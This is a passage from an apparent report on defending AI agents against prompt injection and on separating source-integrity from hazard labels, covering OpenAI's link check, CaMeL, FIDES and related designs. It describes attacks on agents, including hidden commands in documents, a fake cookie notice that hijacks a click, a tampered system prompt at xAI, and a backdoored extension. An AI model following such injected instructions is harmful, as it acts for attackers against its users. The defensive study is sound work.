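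OpenAI's check therefore concerns the exact address:

1. A crawler, a program that explores the public web as a search engine does, builds an index of the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When an agent is about to load an address automatically, the system looks for that address in the index.
3. If the address is there, the agent loads it.
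4. If not, the system either tells the agent to try a different website or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation.

Because the crawler finds addresses independently, its index is unlikely to include one that contains a particular user's secrets, such as a Social Security number, even if the address begins at a famous site. OpenAI claims only that private data is "much less likely" in a public address. Even an address with no private data may reveal a little, since the site's owner learns which page the agent opened.

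OpenAI also says that a page that passes the check may still be untrustworthy, manipulative or otherwise unsafe, and may contain misleading or harmful instructions. The check uses provenance (where the system first saw the address) only to prevent leaks. A page of fake cancer cures passes if the crawler has already found it, while a private link to a colleague's holiday photos fails. Both results are correct for a check on leaks, but a user who took "verified link" to mean "safe page" would be making the common mistake of inferring safety from origin. OpenAI's announcement doesn't report how many leaks the check stops or how often it interrupts someone over a harmless link.

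### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

In March 2026, OpenAI described a broader way to look for danger, called source–sink analysis, in which an attacker needs both a source and a sink. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the system, such as an email or a web page. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data to a third party, following a link or using a tool.

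Connecting two agents can create a danger that neither had alone, even if both pass their own safety tests. For example, an agent that reads strangers' emails and can only show its user a summary has a source but few sinks, and it could be connected to an agent that reads only its user's instructions but can make payments, which has a sink but no obvious source.

OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. Some customers will lie, and a few may make threats. A sensible employer trains staff to resist but assumes that an attempt will eventually succeed, so its software caps refunds and flags suspicious emails.

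A rough calculation shows why the cap matters. If attackers make *n* attempts, each succeeds with probability *q*, and each success costs at most *L*, then

expected loss ≤ *n* × *q* × *L*.

Suppose that there are 200 attempts, the agent resists 99% of them, and a successful attacker can take $5,000. The expected loss could be as high as 200 × 0.01 × $5,000 = $10,000. A $50 cap lowers that limit to $100. To get the same result by training alone, the agent would have to resist 99.99% of attempts. And if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the 200 succeeds is

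1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

These numbers are invented, and real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker who finds a trick that works will use it again. This reuse makes a cap on losses more valuable. A developer can also set *L* directly, whereas *q* is hard to measure and changes as attackers learn.

In most of the attacks on ChatGPT that OpenAI knows about, the agent's training leads it to refuse. The link check covers cases where the agent is persuaded. If information from the conversation is about to go to a third party, the system either shows the user what it would send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. The small applications that ChatGPT creates also run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that can detect unexpected communications.

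The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, gives similar advice. It describes defences against prompt injection as ongoing work, and its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) recommends that companies using agents run them in sandboxes, give them as little access as possible, monitor them for unusual behaviour and keep logs where appropriate.

Limits on actions do little to prevent harm from the answer itself, such as the harmful replies that models wrote after reading honest pages. Source–sink analysis also depends on someone correctly identifying the routes an attacker might use, and developers may overlook a channel they control themselves.

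### Harmful content in an authorised channel

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. Gizmodo quotes xAI as saying that someone made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

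The unauthorised change was made to the company's own system prompt, which has full authority, so a model would have no basis for treating it as a stranger's text. A rule against obeying instructions in tool outputs or quoted text would not have applied.

xAI said the change broke its policies and that whoever made it had circumvented the company's review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The account comes from xAI itself, and its statement left open who was responsible. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident that February.

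Gonzales reported for eWeek that xAI promised stricter review, round-the-clock monitoring and publication of Grok's prompts. Stricter review makes it harder for one person to alter the prompt. Monitoring can catch a harmful change that gets through, and this one was easy to spot because the replies had nothing to do with the questions. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders read the instructions, provided that the published version is the one in use.

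On 29 October 2026, the extension marketplace for Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, offered a tampered version of the Claude Code extension. Cursor's *Security notice* states that Anthropic did not develop this version and that at most 5,000 users were affected.

The tampered extension was available for about 11 hours, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools*. It appeared under Anthropic's verified account on the marketplace, so checking the publisher's name would not have exposed it. Cursor also installs updates automatically unless the user changes a setting. An Anthropic employee said that someone had used access to Cursor's marketplace to upload the copy, and that nobody had broken into Anthropic's own systems. By 2 November, neither company had explained how it happened.

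Arghire (2026), in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*, reports that the malicious code ran as soon as the extension loaded, gathered information about the computer, and tried to give an attacker remote access. On most machines the remote access failed because enabling the necessary service required administrator rights. This supports OpenAI's case for limiting consequences, although the limit was only partial because the code had already sent the attacker details such as the user's name and email address.

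Unlike the attack through the Downloads folder, this one didn't depend on persuading a model, so better training against prompt injection would not have stopped it. A comparison with the copies on Anthropic's official channels could have exposed the tampering. For Grok, an integrity check would have had to compare the live prompt with the last version xAI's reviewers approved. Neither comparison, nor a matching hash, would reveal harmful content that the company itself had approved.

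### When caution makes an agent useless

An agent that distrusted every input and ignored all outside instructions couldn't follow a recipe, fill in a form according to its notes or respect a software project's conventions. Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'", since failing to help usually has downsides too. OpenAI allows users to grant authority implicitly, because they plainly expect coding agents to read and follow project files.

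Part of the objection confuses authority with usefulness. An agent can learn from an email, quote it and act on the facts in it without taking orders from the sender. But this answer doesn't work when the user asks the agent to do whatever the email says. The agent then has to decide which of the sender's requests the user would accept, and it can't do that just by applying a rule that outside text has no authority.

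Asking the user for approval each time is less safe than it seems because people get used to approving. OpenAI warns that strict lists of approved sites can produce so many false alarms that people click through without thinking, and the Model Spec makes the same point about repeated requests to confirm trivial actions. Neither document includes measurements, but a hypothetical example shows why the worry is plausible. Suppose an agent shows its user 40 warnings a week and one in 2,000 concerns a real attack. The user will see about one real attack a year among some 2,000 warnings, and few people would still be reading them carefully. If the system warned only when private data was about to be sent to an unverified address, and this happened once a week, the same attack would be one of about 50 warnings a year.

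Agreeing on limits in advance can also reduce interruptions. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks an assistant to book a business trip. The assistant proposes the dates, a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline, and the user can approve the plan once instead of confirming each booking. The assistant can then ask for separate approval only for riskier actions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends human approval for payments, the use of credentials, data exports, changes to access rights and destructive operations. Developers can enforce such limits in code outside the model, as a later section describes.

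Some decisions, such as the link check sending an agent to a different website, don't need the user's attention. But the user may get a worse answer if the blocked page was harmless and had the best information, and they won't know what they missed unless the agent says it switched sites.

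## Rating source and content separately: earlier systems and the rules for combining labels

When an agent blocks a page or asks for approval, its user needs to know whether the problem is where the page came from or what it contains. Intelligence services have rated sources and information separately since the 1940s, and computer-security researchers worked out rules for labelled data in the 1970s. Their experience suggests how a system could label hazardous content and what can go wrong, though neither group had that use in mind.

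### A letter for the source and a number for the information

The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division devised the Admiralty code during the Second World War, and NATO members still use it. An officer who receives a report rates its source with a letter and its content with a number.

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
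| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The officer should judge the source and the content separately. A report rated A5 comes from someone with an excellent record but contradicts other information. A report rated E1 comes from a known liar, but independent sources confirm it. Grading both reports "medium" would hide this difference.

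Both ratings help a reader decide whether to believe the report. The number measures credibility, not harm, so a medical handbook's figure for a fatal overdose and a correct train timetable could both be rated A1. The officer would need a third character to record that the overdose figure is dangerous.

The letter also covers more than reliability. A later US Army manual bases it on the source's authenticity, trustworthiness and competence, so an officer who doubts that a message is genuine may give it the same letter as a message whose author doesn't know the subject.

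### Whether officers kept the ratings apart

In 1968, Baker, McKendry and Mace reported how officers had used the code in a US Army field exercise. Samet (1975) summarises their results in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*. Fewer than half of the reports had ratings. Of the rated reports, 87% had a letter and number that matched in rank (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and 74% were rated B2.

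Many matches could arise by chance if nearly every source were a B and nearly every report a 2. But chance can't explain all of them. If officers had assigned letters and numbers independently and 74% of the ratings were B2, the other matching pairs could have made up at most

(1 − √0.74)² ≈ 2%,

for a total of 76%. (That is the most favourable case, in which B and 2 are equally common.) The two ratings therefore moved together.

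This doesn't prove the officers did anything wrong, because reliable sources should supply true reports more often. As Samet points out, when an officer knows nothing else about a report, the source's record is the best guide to whether it is true. But if an officer simply sets the number to match the letter, a reader may count the same evidence twice. The exercise couldn't show how often this happened. In a follow-up by Baker and Mace, officers on an intelligence course chose a different letter from the school's answer about 15% of the time and a different number 49% of the time. A flow chart meant to guide them didn't help.

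Samet tested 37 Army captains who were near the end of a similar course. In one task, they saw one of a report's two ratings and estimated how likely each possible value of the other was. Ten captains treated the ratings as independent, in line with the Army's manual. The other 27 expected them to match. If the source was rated C, for example, they thought the content was most likely rated 3.

That task measured how the captains expected the two ratings to pair up, and someone who expects them to match can still rate a real report properly. More worryingly, when the captains were asked directly whether they could truly make the two judgements independently, 24 said no and 13 said yes. Samet had also excluded 12 officers who gave incoherent answers, so the full group may have found the code harder to use than these figures suggest.

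When the captains had both ratings, they relied mainly on the number. On average, they gave an E1 report a 75% chance of being true and an A5 report only 38%. They also disagreed about what the words meant. Their estimates for a report from a "fairly reliable" source ranged from 40% to 80%.

Samet proposed replacing the two ratings with a single probability that the report is true, based on all available evidence, including the source's record. That makes sense for the Admiralty code, because both ratings bear on whether the report is true, but it would not work for source and hazard, which are separate questions.

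The name of a rating also affects how people use it. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) asked 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts to judge pieces of information from their codes alone. The analysts rated E1 above A5 when asked how accurate the information was likely to be, but A5 above E1 when asked how trustworthy it was. The non-experts also found A5 more trustworthy but saw no clear difference in accuracy. The word "trustworthy" seems to have made people think about the source, even though the question was about the information. A developer who labels a document "trusted" to mean that its content is safe can expect similar misreadings.

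Earlier research had suggested that people judge less consistently when the letter and number conflict. That would be a problem for a system that has to mark some documents as both well sourced and hazardous. But Kelly and colleagues, who measured consistency differently, found that analysts were least consistent when the letter and number fully agreed.

Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, argue that methods of this kind mask subjectivity instead of guiding it, and call for flexible guidelines suited to the context. The same criticism applies to hazard ratings. A "hazardous" label alone would have hidden the disagreement among the experts who voted on Fouchier's bird-flu paper. The label is more useful if it also records who assigned it, for what use, and whether anyone disagreed.

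### Protecting secrets and protecting decisions

In the early 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed a model for the US Air Force that restricts where secrets can flow. Each file has a level, such as unclassified, secret or top secret, and each user has a clearance. The Bell–LaPadula model has two main rules:

- A program can't read a file above its user's clearance.
- A program that is reading at one level can't write to a lower one.

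The ban on writing to a lower level matters because a program may contain hidden malicious code. Under the ban, such a program can't copy a secret into a public file, even if it can read the secret.

Kenneth Biba's 1977 model reverses both rules to protect integrity. A program can't read data with lower integrity than its own, and it can't write to data with higher integrity. An anonymous upload therefore can't influence a company's payroll, either directly or through a chain of other files.

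If *s* is an item's secrecy and *i* its integrity, information can flow from *x* to *y* only if

*s*(*x*) ≤ *s*(*y*) under Bell–LaPadula, and

*i*(*x*) ≥ *i*(*y*) under Biba.

These conditions restrict information flow in opposite directions, so a single scale can't represent both secrecy and integrity. If each file had one level for both, information could flow only between files at the same level. Many files would also have no sensible level. A national weather service's forecast needs low secrecy and high integrity, because anyone should be able to read it and an airport should be able to act on it. An anonymous tip needs high secrecy and low integrity, because detectives should keep it secret but shouldn't arrest anyone based on it alone.

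Like secrecy, hazard can carry over from a text to others derived from it. But the owner of a document can decide to end its secrecy by publishing it, and publication doesn't make the content any less dangerous. Once the journals had printed the bird-flu papers, a secrecy label would have read "unclassified", although the methods in them hadn't changed.

A clearance also belongs to a person, whereas hazard depends on what the person does with the text. A document is secret if its owner decides to keep it secret, so the owner can't be wrong about that, but a classifier or a panel can be wrong about hazard.

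### A pair of labels and a rule for combining them

A system can give each item a pair of labels (*i*, *h*), where the integrity *i* is low or high, and the hazard *h* is harmless or hazardous for a stated use. When the system combines items, for instance in a summary, the result gets the label

(*i*₁, *h*₁) combined with (*i*₂, *h*₂) = (min(*i*₁, *i*₂), max(*h*₁, *h*₂)).

A combined result takes the lowest integrity and the highest hazard of any of its inputs. The integrity of the model that combines them should count too, since some models reverse a document's claims when they summarise it.

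The labels then limit what the system can do:

- It can't let an item with low integrity steer its actions.
- It can't release a hazardous item, or act on one, until somebody has reviewed it for that use.

High integrity doesn't give permission to act, because someone with authority still has to ask for the action.

Only endorsement can raise a text's integrity label, as when a person or program compares a copied manual with the publisher's original. Lowering the hazard label requires a separate, explicit review, and the reviewer should be qualified to judge the text for its intended use.

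An advantage of this rule is that the label doesn't depend on how documents are grouped. If a system summarises ten documents in pairs and then summarises the summaries, the result gets the same label as a single summary of all ten. Similarly, 50 copies of a forum post get the same label as one. This is a useful safeguard because the models in *Whose Facts Win?* favoured repeated claims.

### Three documents about a furnace

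Suppose a factory's maintenance agent summarises three items about a furnace that keeps shutting down. The hazard labels apply to both publishing an item and acting on it.

| Item | Integrity | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer's official manual, which explains how to bypass the safety cut-off | High | Hazardous |
| A forum post that recommends cleaning a sensor | Low | Harmless |
| The furnace's own temperature log | High | Harmless |
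| **Summary of all three** | **Low** | **Hazardous** |

The agent can't adjust the furnace based on this summary, because a stranger may have influenced it. It also can't publish the summary without a review, because the text may explain how to bypass the cut-off.

Each label has its own remedy. If an engineer verifies the sensor advice and endorses the post, a new summary will have high integrity but remain hazardous. A reviewer could then approve cleaning the sensor but not bypassing the cut-off. An editor could instead delete the bypass instructions and have someone review what remains. The company could then publish the summary, but the agent still couldn't act on it, because nobody would have verified the forum post.

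Now suppose that the company gives each item a single trust score instead, half for integrity and half for harmlessness. The manual scores 0.5, the forum post 0.5 and the log 1. The average is

(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.67.

If the company accepts anything above 0.6, the summary passes, and the agent can both act on it and publish it. A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem, because every additional log raises the average. With *n* logs, the average is

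(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2),

which is 0.75 for two logs and 0.9 for eight. Anyone who can add enough harmless files can get the summary past any threshold below 1. The content filters that Chu and colleagues tested had a similar weakness.

The company could use the lowest score instead of the average. The summary would then score 0.5 and fail, however many logs it included. But the manual and the forum post would also score 0.5, although the manual needs a safety review and the post needs a check on its origin. An employee who saw only the score wouldn't know which of the two to arrange.

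### When harmless parts make a hazardous whole

The combination rule assumes that the whole is no more hazardous than its worst part, which is sometimes false. One office document might list the hours when a building has no guard, and another might list when cash arrives. Both are routine, but a summary that combines them could help a thief plan a robbery, and the rule would still label it harmless. Security specialists call this the aggregation problem. It also occurs when several unclassified facts together reveal a classified one.

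A language model can create a hazard even from a single harmless page, as in the bomb-threat case.

The system can't check every combination in advance, because 20 documents can be combined in more than a million ways. It can check each result when it is about to use it:

*h*(result) = max(*h*₁, …, *h*ₙ, *h*_new),

where *h*_new comes from a fresh check of the combined text for its intended use. This check can raise the hazard label but can't lower it. It adds a cost to every combination, and it will miss some dangers, especially if it looks at the text without the user's request. It also weakens the guarantee that grouping makes no difference, because a check might catch a danger in an intermediate summary that it would miss in the final one.

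The rule can also overstate hazard. If the agent reduces the furnace manual to the sentence "This furnace has a safety cut-off", the sentence keeps the hazardous label until someone reviews it.

A similar complaint applies to integrity. Three independent strangers who agree are more convincing than one, but under the combination rule their joint account still has low integrity. The Admiralty code, by contrast, gives its best number to information that other sources confirm. The rule's caution is reasonable, because one person can easily pose as three strangers online. Samet also raised the possibility that a few sources might confirm each other by reporting the same highly improbable story. An endorser can take agreement into account after checking that the sources are independent.

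### Labels that drift to the worst value

Without endorsement or review, a label can only stay the same or get worse. Suppose that 5% of items have low integrity and 2% are hazardous, and that these properties are independent. The chance that a combination of *n* items still has high integrity and is labelled harmless is

(0.95 × 0.98)ⁿ = 0.931ⁿ.

That is 49% for ten items and less than 3% for 50. An agent that keeps notes and reuses them could easily combine 50 items in a day. Nearly everything it writes would soon have low integrity or a hazardous label, and the labels would usually not show which texts deserved attention. Security researchers call this label creep. Biba described it in one version of his model, in which a program can read data of any integrity, but its own level falls to that of the lowest-integrity data it has read.

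Label creep can also undermine the checks by producing so many requests for approval that people approve them without reading. An endorsement given this way is worse than none, because other people and programs will rely on it.

More levels would help somewhat. With five levels of hazard, a summary that included a crude joke wouldn't need the same review as one that included a method for making a pathogen. But a mixture would still end up with the label of its most hazardous part.

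A more effective measure is to combine fewer items. If the agent in the example used only the five most relevant items instead of 50, the chance of a clean result would rise from under 3% to about 70%. The system has to keep the other 45 out of the model's input, because any text the model reads can influence what it writes. Some agent systems do this by having a separate model read the untrusted text, as the next section describes.

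It also helps to review items before the system combines them, starting with those it uses most. If the factory's agent will use the furnace manual for 1,000 summaries, the company can prepare an edition without the bypass instructions and have it reviewed once. Summaries based on that edition would no longer inherit a hazardous label from the manual, though each would still need the automatic check for new hazards. If the agent will use a forum post only once, leaving it out may take less work than endorsing it.

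## Carrying both labels through training and agent systems

To use these rules, a developer has to keep both labels attached to a text as it enters a training set or passes through an agent. Most existing systems carry only one kind of label. Some give a model the source of each training document, others mark hazardous documents for it, and several recent agents track the origin of everything they read.

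### What a training record would hold

For training data, the developer could store a record alongside each document. The table shows two invented records, with hazard scores from 0 (harmless) to 5.

| Field | Virology paper | List of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A journal's website | The developer's own data-generation run |
| Hash | Matches the journal's copy | Matches the file saved after the run |
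| Collection date | 3 March 2026 | 9 May 2026 |
| Contributor or generating model | The paper's authors | A model whose system prompt says it loves owls |
| Hazard score for training | 4 | 0 |
| Who scored the hazard | A classifier, then two virologists, who disagreed | A classifier |

The paper's source record is excellent, so the hazard score is the developer's only reason to hold it back. For the number list, the only sign of a subliminal learning risk is the entry for the model that generated it.

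The hazard score should come from a separate process that doesn't see the rows about the source. Most of the Army captains in Samet's study said they couldn't judge source and content independently, and a classifier trained on ratings from people who saw the journal's name could also let the source influence its hazard scores.

The records take up little storage. At 500 bytes each, records for the roughly 155 million documents in the largest poisoning experiment would total less than 80 gigabytes. Of the fields in each record, the hazard score takes the most resources to produce, as discussed below.

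Developers use these records, but the model receives only the text unless someone adds a label to it. Researchers have tried this with source labels and with hazard labels.

### Web addresses in the training text

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the source site's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, above each document for the first 90% of training. They left the domain names out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them.

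A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7 after ordinary training. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so using the addresses reduced the data needed by a third. The researchers ran each experiment only once, but found gains at four model sizes and with three collections of web text.

The addresses could also steer the finished model. When a prompt began with Wikipedia's address, the model's output was several times less toxic than an ordinary model's output without an address. Made-up addresses also worked. For example, starting a prompt with www.factquizmaster.com improved answers to common-knowledge questions.

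So the model had learned what text from a given kind of site tends to look like. It could not check whether an address was genuine, and anyone who writes a prompt can type one. Further tests with scrambled addresses suggested that, in training, addresses mainly help group documents from the same source. Wikipedia's address makes swearing less likely because Wikipedia articles seldom contain swearing. The address would do little to prevent an accurate paragraph on lethal doses, because such a paragraph would fit in an encyclopedia.

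*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) comes closest to testing a combined label. It tested web addresses, quality scores, and topic and format categories, separately and together. Only the address sped up training, and adding the other labels to it brought no further gain. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that other detailed labels can also help, but coarse ones didn't, and two useful labels together were no better in the end than one. A six-point hazard score is coarse, so it probably wouldn't speed up training, and a developer would then have to justify including it on safety grounds alone.

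Source labels can also have a drawback. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages with known rules and found that the labels improved performance on long prompts but not on short ones. Models that had relied on labels were worse at identifying the kind of text from a few words.

### Warning tags for hazardous text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, labelled documents for hazard instead. Two classifiers scored each document from 0 to 5, and the researchers kept the higher score, so a harmful document would escape notice only if both classifiers missed it. They had a model rewrite texts scoring 1 to 3 to add context and explanations. They turned texts scoring 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then turned the dialogues into moral lessons.

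They also inserted a special marker for potentially unsafe content at random points in hazardous passages. A model trained on these passages learns to predict the marker when a text becomes hazardous. While the model writes, the system can compare several possible continuations and discard the half most likely to lead to the marker.

The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and gave them the usual safety training. All the models then refused nearly every harmful request. Differences between the models appeared after further training on school math problems, which can weaken refusals, as described earlier.

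| Pretraining data | Successful attacks after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a hazard score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score-0 text plus rewritten texts | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The full method, including warning tags | 8.4% |

Training on only the safest text made the model more vulnerable to attacks that tested whether it would go along with harmful requests. A model may need some exposure to such requests to learn to refuse them. This result is consistent with the success of the *Deep Ignorance* filter, which removed particular facts.

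About 30% of attacks succeeded when the researchers added the tags only after pretraining, compared with about 8% when the tags were in the pretraining data.

None of this involved a source label, but rewritten text needs one. In an example from the paper, a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation between a child and a parent. The child mentions people "hanging from trees", but there are no trees in the original page. The new version may be gentler, but it is no longer what the page's author wrote, so its record should name both the original page and the model that rewrote it.

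No published experiment appears to have trained a model with both source and hazard labels and measured what each contributed.

### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Scoring harm separately in human feedback goes back at least to 2023, when Dai and colleagues published *Safe RLHF*. Their raters compared answers once for helpfulness and once for harm, and also marked each answer as safe or unsafe. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harm judgments. A positive cost means the answer is harmful, so zero is the boundary between safe and harmful answers, which an ordinary reward model lacks.

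If *R* is an answer's reward and *C* its cost, training looks for the model with the highest average *R* whose average *C* stays below a limit *d*. In practice, it maximises

*R* − *λC*,

and raises *λ* when the average cost is above the limit or lowers it when the average is below. The weight on harm therefore adjusts during training. With fixed weights, as in the earlier example of flattery, a large enough gain on one score can always make up for a loss on the other.

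A limit on the average can still hide rare, serious harm. Suppose that 99 answers each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50. The average is

(50 − 99) / 100 = −0.49,

which meets a limit of zero. A developer who is worried about the one bad answer also needs a limit on individual answers.

Besides these scores for the answers, the developer should keep a separate record of each rater's training, the exact question they answered, and how often they agreed with expert checks on helpfulness and on harm. A former content marketer may be an excellent judge of tone but unable to spot a dangerous dose. If the developer used a single accuracy figure for her, her ratings would get too much weight on harm or too little on tone. If a rater turns out to be dishonest, the developer can use the record to find that person's ratings and retrain both models without them. Separate scores don't help,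 however, when raters all miss the same problem.

### CaMeL: a plan that outside text can't change

Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, track labels in ordinary code, so no text can make a model ignore them. Both use a division of labour that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A planner, a language model with access to tools, works from the user's request and normally doesn't see untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't use tools.

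CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, works roughly as follows:

1. The planner reads the user's request and writes a complete program for the task before it sees any outside data.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs a fact from an email or web page, the quarantined model extracts it. The interpreter stores the result in a variable that the planner never sees.
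4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may receive it. A value calculated from other values inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy and stops any call that breaks it.

If a user asks CaMeL to send her manager a summary of a report, a hidden command in the report can't add another recipient, because the planner writes the program before the system reads the report. The report can still affect the summary's content. CaMeL also works poorly when a user asks it to follow the instructions in an email, since the planner can't write the steps without reading the email.

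*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that protective designs like CaMeL and FIDES have reduced task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks.

The loss is larger when an agent operates a whole computer by clicking and typing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL for this and kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for everything that might appear there. The average program was 213 lines long, compared with about 52 on AgentDojo.

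Foerster and colleagues also found an attack that leaves the program intact. Many of the programs include a step for closing cookie notices. An attacker can place a fake notice inside an advertisement, and the quarantined model identifies it as the notice to click. The agent follows its plan and ends up on the attacker's website. CaMeL's policies can restrict a tool for sending email because its purpose is clear, but the effect of a click depends on what is under the cursor, so the researchers left those policies out.

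### FIDES: one labelled step at a time

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues at Microsoft describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, chooses its next action after each result instead of writing the whole program in advance. Every item has an integrity label and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read the item. Integrity labels follow the combination rule in the previous section. Only people who may read all of the original items may read anything derived from them. If Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one file, and Ben, Cleo and Dev another, only Ben and Cleo may read a summary of both.

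Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise their three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague.

1. The user's request is trusted, so the planner starts with trusted input.
2. The planner calls the email tool, and code around the tool labels the text of the emails as untrusted.
3. Showing that text to the planner would make its whole input untrusted. FIDES therefore stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
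4. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise the variable. The summary goes into a new variable, which is also untrusted.
5. The planner proposes to send the summary. Before it goes out, code checks either that the decision to send it came from trusted input or that the colleague may read everything it draws on. For some tools, the policy can require both.

The policy can allow this even though the summary is untrusted, because no email influenced the decision to send it or the choice of recipient. But an email could still cause the quarantined model to write an empty or false summary.

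Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what a text says. The planner can request a yes or no from the quarantined model, which is too short to contain an instruction. It can also open the variable and read the whole text, but its input then becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks most later actions that matter. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) object in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* that even a yes or no can do harm, for instance if it determines whether the agent makes a payment.

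The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

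Under attack, the basic agent without checks carried out 152 injected tasks. FIDES without checks still carried out 21, so hiding text from the planner wasn't enough by itself. With checks, neither agent carried out any.

Average completion across the four environments fell from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES with checks, although the basic agent did worse with the same checks (42%). Some of the loss came from GPT-4o's difficulty with variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Other failures were by design, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy should prevent.

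The perfect security result depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels covered every attack in the test. A company using FIDES would have to predict which fields an attacker could reach. The result also excludes attacks that only changed the wording of an answer.

One test shows that a source label guarantees little about an action. A user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large payment, decided it was suspicious without reading the description, and changed the password. The policy allowed this because the amount and date came from trusted fields.

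### Endorsement with fewer interruptions

Later designs are meant to recover some of the lost usefulness. Kolluri and colleagues' agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES but gives the planner information about the labels and policies, so the planner can avoid steps that would need approval. With the o4-mini model, PRUDENTIA needed about 19 human approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, compared with 37 for FIDES. It completed nearly as many tasks (73.2%, compared with 75.7% for FIDES).

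PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a text before the agent reads it. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. This saves time but makes a careless approval more serious, because a user who recognises the sender and skims the list may miss a harmful item, which the agent will then treat as trusted. The researchers assume that users review requests properly, and they don't cover malicious text in sources the system already trusts.

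Seip and colleagues' design, SA-CUA, endorses some information without asking the user. Suppose an agent needs a Python package that prints coloured text and finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post. One part of the system, which has no access to the post, uses trusted sources to work out which names would be acceptable. Ordinary code then checks whether "termcolor" is among them. The post's author can make this check fail but can't make the system accept a name of their choice.

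The design covers the whole screen by default and reveals only regions it can show are under the site operator's control. In one set of tests, it completed 86.2% of tasks, compared with 18.5% for the computer-use version of CaMeL, and no attacks succeeded. Like PRUDENTIA, it assumes nobody has tampered with the trusted sources. A match for "termcolor" confirms the package's name but doesn't show that its latest version is harmless.

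*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to using two labels in an agent. Just before each tool call, the system checks whether untrusted text could have influenced the call and, separately, whether the user's request authorises the call's effects. In tests on eight benchmarks with three model families, it had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14, while ordinary performance fell by at most three percentage points. Switching off parts of the system in 1,167 matched cases showed that most of the security benefit came from checking effects.

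That is good evidence for checking more than the source. But an authorised effect can still be harmful. If a user asks the agent to email a stranger an accurate method for making a poison, the call can pass both checks. The tested version can also restore some calls that the influence check would block, so the strictest formal guarantee doesn't cover that version.

### What a source-only label leaves open

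*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) takes the source-based approach furthest. A text's permissions depend on the channel it arrived through, regardless of its content. From most to least trusted, the channels are the operator's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents, and results from the web and other tools. When texts are combined, the result takes the lowest trust level among them, as in FIDES.

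Code outside the model takes the task from the most trusted channel and allows an outside action only if the inputs that control it are trusted enough. The model rewrites each less trusted text as plain information, removing any commands, and then answers from the cleaned texts, each tagged with its trust level.

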